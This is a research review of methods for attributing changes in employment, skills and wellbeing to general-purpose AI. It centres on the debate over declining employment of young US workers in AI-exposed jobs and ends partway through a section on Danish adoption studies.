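# Attributing and monitoring the long-term effects of general-purpose AI on work, thinking and wellbeing

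## What it takes to trace a social trend to AI

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a letter, write software, explain algebra or keep someone company. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

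Use on that scale could plausibly alter how people work, think and feel. Work here covers the number of jobs, who gets them and what they pay. Cognition covers the skills people keep or lose, what students learn, and how carefully people check answers before trusting them. Wellbeing covers loneliness, emotional dependence and mental health. Interest rates, a pandemic, smartphones and much else were already changing all of these when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Attribution means establishing how much of a change AI caused and how much would have happened anyway.

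### From a capable model to a national trend

A model that can do a task affects a social trend only once people use it and change how they work, study or spend their evenings as a result. Enough of them must change in the same direction to move a national average. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, describes much the same sequence for jobs, from capability to adoption to redesigned workflows to aggregate outcomes.

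Labour-market figures illustrate how much smaller the numbers get between the ends of that chain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks of around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. It puts the share of US workers who used general-purpose AI in mid-2025 at 46%. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses survey figures in which employed Americans spent only 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using it between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. These percentages have different denominators, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. But anyone looking for consequences based on the 60% figure should know that workers had so far used AI for only a small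 part of the working week.

Each link in the chain also poses its own problem for inference. At the capability end, data on actual AI use by occupation are scarce, so researchers mostly work with exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. These scores don't measure use, so an occupation can score high while its workers use little AI, or the reverse. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that the various exposure scores disagree with one another, and that the ranking of occupations may change as AI does.

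Adoption, meaning actual use by a person, firm or institution, is closer to what matters, but it introduces selection, because the people and firms that choose AI already differ from those that do not. In the US figures that Bengio and colleagues report, use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, so a crude comparison of adopters with everyone else largely compares media and software companies with builders and farms. Causation can also run in the other direction. Lee points out that a labour shortage may push a firm to invest in AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with existing mental health vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily. A survey that finds lower wellbeing among heavy users therefore does not establish which came first.

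People who have the tool also use it in different ways. One student asks a chatbot for a hint and another pastes in the whole problem set, but both would answer yes to a questionnaire that asks "do you use AI?" Lee raises the same problem for workers: two people in one role may use the same model quite differently, and the logs that would show the difference usually belong to a company.

Effects on the whole population are the hardest to infer from studies of individuals. Bengio and colleagues report productivity gains of 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, but these gains don't show whether employment will rise or fall. A firm may hire if customers want much more of its output once the price drops, but it may need fewer people if they want the same amount. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, points out that experiments on individual workers leave out these reactions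 of firms and markets.

### The comparison that nobody can observe

Any claim that AI caused a change depends on what would have happened over the same period without AI. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group that was less exposed to AI.

The estimate will be wrong if there is a confounder, a factor that affects both who is exposed to AI and the outcome. For example, the firms quickest to adopt AI may also depend heavily on borrowed money. When interest rates rise, these firms hire less, and an analyst who looks only at AI use will attribute the drop in hiring to AI. This concern arises in research on young workers in the United States, where Meng and Chen cite one estimate that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of a measured fall in employment.

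A randomised trial deals with selection and confounding by letting chance decide who gets AI, so that the groups differ only by luck at the start. No one can run such a lottery over a national economy or a generation of schoolchildren. For trends of that size the workhorse is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an exposed group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group:

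$$\text{DiD} = (Y_{\text{exposed, after}} - Y_{\text{exposed, before}}) - (Y_{\text{other, after}} - Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

Here $Y$ is the average outcome, such as employment. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups and any shock that affects both equally. It relies on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if AI had never arrived.

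It also relies on an assumption that gets much less attention, that AI does not affect people in the comparison group. Such an effect is called a spillover. An invented example shows how badly a spillover can distort the results.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of jobs start with 100 workers each. After AI arrives, the jobs exposed to it have 97 workers and the others have 105. The estimated effect is (97 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −3 − 5 = −8, which is naturally read as AI having destroyed eight exposed jobs.

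Now suppose the economy was growing a little, and both groups would have reached 101 workers without AI. Suppose also that AI moved four workers from exposed jobs to the others, leaving 101 − 4 = 97 in exposed jobs and 101 + 4 = 105 in the others. The true effect on exposed jobs is −4, half the estimate. The true effect on total employment is zero, since the total is 202 with or without AI.

Parallel trends holds perfectly in this example, and an analyst could check it against years of earlier data and find nothing wrong. But the comparison group was supposed to show what would have happened without AI, and AI had already changed it. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove that when spillovers are possible and the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the method recovers the total effect on the treated group minus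 the spillover on the comparison group. In the example, that is −4 − (+4) = −8.

Any given estimate also fits infinitely many pairs of effects. The observed numbers in the example, 97 and 105, are equally consistent with every row below.

| Each group without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Effect on total employment | DiD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0 | +8 | +8 | −8 |
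| 101 | −4 | +4 | 0 | −8 |
| 105 | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 109 | −12 | −4 | −16 | −8 |

So an estimate of −8 could mean that the whole economy gained eight jobs or lost sixteen. An estimate of zero is also ambiguous, because AI may have had no effect or may have helped or hurt both groups by the same amount.

### Why relative effects do not add up to an economy

Most studies of AI and employment compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed. Their results cannot, on their own, give AI's effect on total employment, because the comparison cancels out any effect that is the same for both groups (see the table). It would miss growth that occurs everywhere because AI makes firms more productive, and it would also miss a general slump caused by AI.

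The bias can go either way. Meng and Chen note that displaced workers who move into less exposed jobs enlarge the measured relative decline, as in the row that starts from 101. If laid-off office workers stop eating out and restaurants let waiters go, the comparison group shrinks too and the estimate is too small, as in the bottom row.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole and colleagues found that demand fell for occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while firms' higher productivity raised employment across all occupations. These effects largely cancelled out, so the overall effect was small. Someone who had read only the relative result would have expected large job losses.

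Researchers have partial remedies for spillovers. When a policy affects one place, they can compare it with areas too far away for the effects to reach. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) develops this approach. It works when spillovers stay local but fails when a shock in one large economy reaches distant ones. It suits AI poorly because a chatbot becomes available almost everywhere on the same day. Mealli and Viviens instead add assumptions, for instance about how the groups would have changed without the treatment or about the form of the spillover. These assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects, but the result then depends on them, and more data on the same two groups will not test them all.

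AI can also affect non-users in studies of skills and wellbeing, although people discuss this less. A student who doesn't use a chatbot may still get a lower grade if the teacher marks on a curve and classmates hand in AI-written essays. Someone without a companion app may see less of a friend who has one. In both cases, AI affects the non-user, so researchers can't treat that person as an example of life without AI.

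### Effects that take time

Some effects lag behind adoption. A company can buy AI licences quickly, but it may need years to reorganise its teams, retrain its staff and change whom it hires. The United Nations panel uses the productivity J-curve to explain how rapid technical progress can coexist for a while with weak national productivity figures. The idea is that firms must build up data, skills and new ways of working before their output rises. Lee notes that official figures on employment and wages also arrive late, and that statisticians then revise them repeatedly.

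An early finding of "no effect" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, as Meng and Chen show for employment. Workers' own reports imply that each hour spent with AI saves a little over a third of an hour. If employers used all of that saving to reduce employment, it would fall by 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen then used US household survey data to re-estimate a comparison of more and less exposed workers by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. Their result could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39%, so a study can find no clear decline even if every saved hour has gone into job cuts. The 0.39% figure is rough because it relies on strong assumptions, including that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure scores and that there are no spillovers related to exposure. But with so few working hours spent with AI, even a serious effect could fall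 within the margin of error.

The technology also changes during the study. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a three-year study would span five to nine doublings, and participants would finish with a very different tool from the one they started with. This breaks another condition for difference-in-differences, which Mealli and Viviens list as "no hidden version of treatment". Using AI in 2023 and using AI in 2026 are different treatments, so an estimate that averages over them may not describe the effect of either.

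One response is to score occupations' exposure again at each stage of AI's development. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does this for four stages and tests whether employment fell more in the occupations whose exposure grew most. Over three years, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with about 1.9% lower employment. The standard error was 1.45 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of about 1%. Updating the scores makes the comparison fairer, but a precise estimate would still need more years of data.

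Changes in habits take even longer to appear. A worker who relies on AI for a month may only be adjusting to a new tool, and the old skill may return as soon as the tool is gone. Relying on it for ten years, or throughout childhood, could have more lasting effects. Bengio and colleagues identify the difference between temporary adjustment and lasting change as a central difficulty for policy on human autonomy. They think it matters most in education, where early use of AI may shape how children's skills and habits develop. An experiment lasting a few weeks can't show whether such changes will last, however well researchers design it.

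### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about AI before its long-term effects are clear, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may choose measures that are ineffective or harmful, and may then entrench them. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society open to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to the fact that AI developers hold information that outsiders lack.

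The United Nations panel describes the same dilemma, with more stress on the danger that the evidence will arrive too late to use. Its view is not really independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites that report on this point. Still, the claim about timing follows from the lags above, so it does not depend much on either source's authority. The dilemma is probably worse for early schooling, which a cohort of pupils cannot repeat, than for employment, where a government can adjust unemployment benefits when the job figures worsen.

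Bengio and colleagues identify data on AI adoption and its links to employment as the main gap in labour-market evidence. Most studies use stand-ins such as exposure because figures on actual use by occupation are rare, particularly outside the United States, and researchers struggle to connect the usage data they have to employment, wages or hiring. Research has also focused much more on the jobs AI might remove than on the jobs it creates or how careers change, although the effect on total employment depends on both job losses and job creation. There is also little evidence on how to protect workers, and studies of retraining, the most commonly proposed remedy, have had mixed results.

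Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to form their own goals and judgements and act on them. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, which makes it hard to measure, and they have little access to records of how people actually talk with chatbots and companion apps. On mental health, Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular condition, but also a lack of the systematic studies that could show it. They consider it highly speculative that many small losses of individual judgement could add up to a failure of institutions, and nobody has a method for detecting this.

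They also find very little longitudinal research, the kind that follows the same people over years. This gap gets harder to fill as time passes. A study that begins now can still follow its participants from here on, but it can't show what the many who already use AI were like before they started, unless somebody happened to measure them then.

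## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States

Monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, provide a baseline for employment from well before ChatGPT. ADP handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million people. In August 2025, three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used a sample of these records to show that employment of people in their early twenties was falling behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. They named their paper after the canaries that miners once carried to detect gas, because young workers might feel an effect before everyone else. Their headline figure for the relative decline rose from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026.

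These three numbers don't all measure the same thing, and the study presents none of them as the effect of AI. It is still worth examining closely, because critics have proposed many other causes and its authors have tested most of them.

### The payroll records and the exposure scores

In the latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018, which lets them examine trends before ChatGPT.

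The sample keeps the same firms throughout, so a company's switch to or from ADP isn't counted as hiring or firing. This also excludes start-ups and firms that closed, so the sample leans towards companies that did well. Employment in the panel grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls. Manufacturers and large firms are over-represented, and firms with fewer than ten employees are almost absent.

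About 30% of the workers have no recorded job title, and many of these gaps were filled from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 with the gaps filled, and 8% without filling them.

The main exposure score comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each occupation. A task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by this score and split the list into fifths. The least exposed fifth includes dishwashers, cleaners and plumbers, and the most exposed fifth includes software developers and customer service representatives. The number of workers in each fifth varies widely. In the similar sample behind the Stanford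 Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the least exposed fifth held 6.4% of workers in November 2022 and the most exposed fifth held 38.3%.

The paper also divides workers into six age groups, from 22–25 up to 50 and over. The youngest group held only 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's sample, so it could do very badly without much effect on the total.

### Who lost ground and who did not

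Total employment shows no sign of mass displacement. It rose by about 6% in the payroll sample, and by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, between November 2022 and June 2026.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, and the authors find no persistent gap between more and less exposed jobs for workers over 35. Declines among people aged 26 to 30 were smaller than for the youngest group and statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

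Firms seem to have reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them. The gap in hiring between the most and least exposed jobs opened after 2022. Separations, which include both resignations and dismissals, fell among young workers, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If employers had been directly replacing junior staff with AI, separations should have risen.

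Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries hardly changed, with little difference by age or exposure, and saw no obvious link between exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. Their records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs, so they would not show changes in those. Wages may also be slow to adjust.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimates how much people delegate each kind of task to Claude and how much they work through the task with it. In a regression that included both kinds of use and the overall amount of use, only delegation was associated with a significant decline in employment among the youngest workers. Their employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the association weakened steadily with age. It isn't obvious why interest rates or the pandemic,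 rather than AI, would produce this pattern. However, the usage figures come from a single company's product, and occupations where people delegate a lot to Claude may have other things in common.

### How 13% became 19%

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, reported a 16% relative decline "controlling for firm-level shocks", as they had with the 13% in August. For each age group, the regression behind both figures is

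$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

Here $y_{f,q,t}$ is the number of workers that firm $f$ employs in exposure group $q$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_{f,q}$ accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and $\beta_{f,t}$ absorbs any change in a given month that affects all of the firm's jobs in that age group by the same proportion. The remaining term, $\gamma_{q,t}$, is the change in employment in group $q$ since November 2022 compared with the least exposed fifth at the same firm.

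Suppose a bank loses business when interest rates rise and cuts its junior staff by a tenth in every type of job. Banks employ many people in exposed jobs, so the cut would look like an effect of AI in the raw figures, but the firm control removes it. If the bank instead stops hiring junior analysts but keeps hiring security guards, the control doesn't remove the effect, because the shock hit some jobs harder than others within the same firm. The regression can't show whether AI, remote work or expensive credit caused this change. The control can also remove some of AI's own effect, for instance when a firm with many exposed jobs loses customers to an AI product and shrinks as a whole.

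The 19% has no such control, and it compares different groups. It sets the two most exposed fifths against the other three:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the change and say they prefer the simpler figure because it needs no modelling choices. They also give enough detail to follow each measure over time.

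| Relative decline, ages 22–25 | August 2025 version (data to July 2025) | August 2026 version (data to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three, no controls | 15% | 19% |
| Most exposed fifth against least, firm controls | 11.7 log points (p = 0.02) | 5.3 log points (p = 0.26) |
| Second most exposed fifth against least, firm controls | 10.5 log points (p = 0.02) | 12.8 log points (p = 0.02) |

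The raw gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, but the estimate behind the original headline fell from 11.7 to 5.3 log points and is no longer statistically significant. A looser rule for which firms to include gives a significant estimate of 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth, so there is still evidence of a decline. According to the paper, these estimates are the most sensitive to two improvements in the data, a better match between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores and the filling in of missing job titles. The smaller estimate therefore mostly reflects better data rather than a change in the labour market, and the earlier figure was less reliable than it appeared.

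The 16% figure is also slightly too high. The November version puts the estimate behind it at 15 log points, which is a fall of about 14%, since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. The 16% looks like the inverse ratio ($e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$), which would be how far the least exposed group had pulled ahead.

The figures 13, 16 and 19 come from two different series, so they do not form a single trend. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 19 percentage points without firm controls and around 7% with them. Part of this difference may arise because the regression can only use firms that employ young people in both kinds of job. Still, it suggests that much of the raw gap lies between firms, where many things besides AI could be responsible.

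### Interest rates

Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) give the best-known rival account in *Looking for the Ladder*. They blame the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises, which began in March 2022 and were the steepest in forty years. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of capital, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

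They argue that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets the young, because it shrinks only the youngest age group. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it. The paper's vacancy data fit this explanation, since advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

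Google sells AI, so its economists' employer has an interest in the answer, but their argument can be judged on the data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using Zens and colleagues' measure of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, they found that the more AI-exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The decline among exposed young workers appeared in occupations with both low and high sensitivity to rates.

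The August 2026 revision adds a formal test. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths, using the panel of firms that starts in 2018.

| What the regression adjusts for | Gap since November 2022, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
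| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result, but the measure used is too poor for the regression to adjust for them properly. It is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

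The timing is better evidence that interest rates don't fully explain the gap, which kept growing through mid-2026 even after rates stopped rising and then fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also address the ageing arithmetic. They accept that a general slowdown could hurt exposed young workers more, because many of them need a degree for their jobs and so start work at 22 or later. But they find a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where more and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new recruits.

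Public data make it harder to rule out an ordinary downturn as the cause of the recent decline in young workers' relative employment. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used official employment records by industry and state to measure how much further young workers had fallen behind older ones in exposed industries than in other industries. This relative decline was 17.8 log points since 2022, compared with 16.8 in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 19.3 after 2008. Language models did not cause the two earlier declines. In those episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas recently their employment has held steady or grown slightly. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the recent decline to AI from their data, and that they cannot rule out interest rates as a cause either.

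### The pandemic boom and the tax on software research

Technology firms and others hired heavily during the pandemic, and some of the later decline may be a correction. The August revision addresses this possibility, which the February note doesn't discuss. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of the longer panel had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about another 17 points.

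Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction should have ended once employment was back to normal, but this one continued for more than three years. That is a fair argument against the boom as a full explanation. The same figures also pose a problem for the AI explanation, because the relative decline was roughly five points a year both between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release and afterwards. The figures alone give no particular reason to treat November 2022, the month of the release, as a turning point. One cause may have replaced another at about that time, or a single slower cause may have been at work throughout.

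Another possible explanation is a 2022 change to Section 174 of the US tax code, which stopped firms from deducting research spending, including the cost of developing software, in the year they spent it. This made programmers more expensive to employ just before ChatGPT appeared. The February note doesn't address this explanation either, but the August revision tests it in a footnote by leaving out the jobs and firms that the tax change affects most. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap is 19.3 percentage points for all occupations, 19.0 without computer occupations, and 16.6 without technology firms. The tax change may well have hurt young programmers, but it can't account for most of the gap, which is nearly as large among other workers. These results also count against explaining the gap by a slump confined to the technology industry.

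### Remote work and education

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because jobs people can do from home on a computer tend to be ones a language model can help with. Managers may find it hard to train beginners they rarely meet. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% over the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025.

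The February note didn't discuss remote work. In the August revision, adjusting for it reduces the gap only slightly (see the table above). The decline also appears in exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

The economists Lambert and Schindler got the opposite result when they used online professional profiles and job adverts to study the share of new recruits who are junior. Once they allowed for remote work, the link with AI exposure largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and found that the AI link grew stronger while the remote-work link shrank. They defined junior staff by age rather than by the seniority of the role, which may matter. Apart from this and the different datasets, the two analyses are much the same. Nobody has yet explained why they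 conflict, so neither result is a strong reason to reject the other.

Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree reduces the headline gap more than any other adjustment in the table, from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so it is no longer distinguishable from zero.

How to interpret this depends on why education matters. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. If so, the adjustment rightly removes a confounder. But language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach. If AI is reducing demand for that knowledge, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The paper treats the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems right. No occupation in the least exposed fifth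 has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few cases that could show which explanation is correct.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* infers that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the youth labour market. Unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs. The inference is reasonable for the youth labour market as a whole, but it is weaker for particular occupations, because some highly exposed ones, such as customer service, employ many people without degrees.

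### A decline that started too early

AI can't have reduced hiring before employers had AI that was good enough to use. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that, for young software developers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to other companies' software only that March, and it didn't launch a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. In a Census Bureau survey from the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

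Others put the start of the decline earlier still. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the drop in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects that remote work contributed. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* finds that recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers had been shrinking since the 2010s, apart from a brief recovery after the pandemic.

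In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with the firm controls in place, the decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier declines were probably due, at least in part, to other factors. A 2024 start fits the spread of usable business tools much better than an earlier one, which makes the AI explanation more plausible for the later period.

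This is also a problem for the 19% figure, which is unadjusted and counts from November 2022. It therefore includes months when the authors think the gap was partly due to something other than AI. A raw gap measured from the start of 2024 would better fit their view of the timing.

In the summary accompanying the August revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*) ask whether AI is causing these changes and answer, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." The evidence supports that answer. Interest rates, the boom, the tax change and an early start can each explain part of the decline, mostly before 2024. The gap's continued widening since then, together with its link to delegated tasks, is harder to explain without AI, though remote work and education remain possible explanations.

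### Why graduate unemployment did not jump in 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether the summer of 2026 was a bad time to graduate, as would be expected if AI were shutting young people out of work. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and covers people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

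They found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They also counted "sidelined" graduates, whom the official rate leaves out because they want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate but revealed no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to how much remote work an occupation allows.

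This result and the payroll study's can both be right, partly because they measure different outcomes. The payroll study counts jobs of a certain kind, while Fairlie and Wu count people without any job. In November 2022, of every 100 young workers in the payroll sample, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the rest. Employment has since fallen 11% in the first group, to about 51, and risen 10% in the second, to about 47. Total employment of the age group has therefore fallen by only 2%, even though the gap between the two groups is 19%. A graduate who would have become a programmer but works in a restaurant instead adds to that gap but not to the unemployment rate.

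The two studies also cover groups that only partly overlap. The payroll study includes a 23-year-old customer service worker without a degree, but Fairlie and Wu include such a worker only in a comparison group. A graduate who returns to university because the job market is poor drops out of their sample.

Fairlie and Wu's comparisons could also miss a gradual decline. They test whether 2026 was worse than the previous four summers, but most of those summers fall within the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure from November 2022. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group. If graduates who can't find professional work take jobs that others would have had, unemployment rises in both groups and the difference between them stays small. This spillover wouldn't explain the absence of a rise compared with earlier summers, however.

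Finally, the payroll sample may exaggerate the difference in employment growth between more and less exposed jobs. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a much larger national survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows much faster employment growth for young people in the most exposed jobs. A revision to the survey's population weights explains some of this difference. Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at small or new firms that the payroll panel leaves out.

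Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a large rise in graduate unemployment, at least up to August 2026, but weak evidence about whether AI has changed which jobs graduates get. Neither study follows individuals from university into work, so neither can identify graduates who wanted to be programmers but took restaurant jobs, or measure how much less they earn.

### Data that could separate AI from its rivals

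The most useful missing data would show which firms use AI. ADP removes firms' names before researchers see the records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't link a firm's hiring to its adoption of AI. They compared states instead, and found the sharpest decline among exposed young workers in the states where people use Claude most. This is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, because states that use a lot of AI may also have a lot of remote work and technology firms. Meng and Chen call for records of each employer's recruitment, replacement of leavers and dismissals, linked to its AI use measured before the hiring decision. The timing matters because a firm may turn to AI after deciding to recruit less. In Denmark, where such links exist, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers but no connection with whether their employers encouraged AI use.

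Each rival explanation would also need a better test. For interest rates, researchers could measure how young workers in each occupation responded to the 2022 rises, instead of using a measure from before 2020. For remote work, they could compare employers that brought staff back to the office with employers that did not, within the same exposed occupations. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover at the employers that brought staff back, even if both groups use AI equally.

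A different way of measuring exposure may account for differences in education. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score university subjects by the jobs that graduates in each subject typically went into before generative AI spread. These scores allow comparisons among graduates, which removes the crude difference between people with and without degrees. Most students who graduated in 2023 had picked a subject before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have chosen it in response. Subjects that lead to exposed jobs may still lead to remote ones, so the method would need to be combined with the comparison of employers.

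Better coverage would help with all of these. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data as frequent records of every job in the country, including the worker's age and occupation. Iscenko and Curto Millet want researchers to track vacancies and pay alongside employment, because vacancies began to fall months before employment did.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP publish a dashboard that updates the payroll figures every month. They warn that it measures correlation, not causation. The dashboard covers 25,000 firms that have been in the data for five years, and the five-year window moves forward each month. If the lab keeps that rule, then from late 2027 the window will begin after ChatGPT's release, leaving the dashboard without a baseline from before generative AI.

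## Danish workers and firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores don't show who uses AI, and the ADP payroll study had no data on which employers had adopted it. The alternative is to find out who has adopted AI and compare them with people or firms in the same line of work who haven't. The main problem with this comparison is selection, because adopters may have already differed from non-adopters before they started using AI.

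### Surveys joined to pay records

The most detailed study of this kind comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time: software developers, office clerks, IT and customer support staff, teachers, journalists, accountants, financial advisers, and people who work in law, marketing or human resources. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete replies each time. Because Statistics Denmark drew the sample from its registers, the researchers could match the replies to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

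By then about 43% of these workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% had one that banned it. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size and productivity explained very little of whether it encouraged use. Similar firms therefore seem to have taken different approaches, which helps the comparison, though they may still have differed in ways the registers don't record, such as the quality of management.

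### A pay premium older than ChatGPT

Chatbot users earn more than non-users of the same age, sex, experience and occupation. The gap is about 9% for users whose employers encourage chatbot use and 4% for other users. These figures alone don't show that chatbots raise pay.

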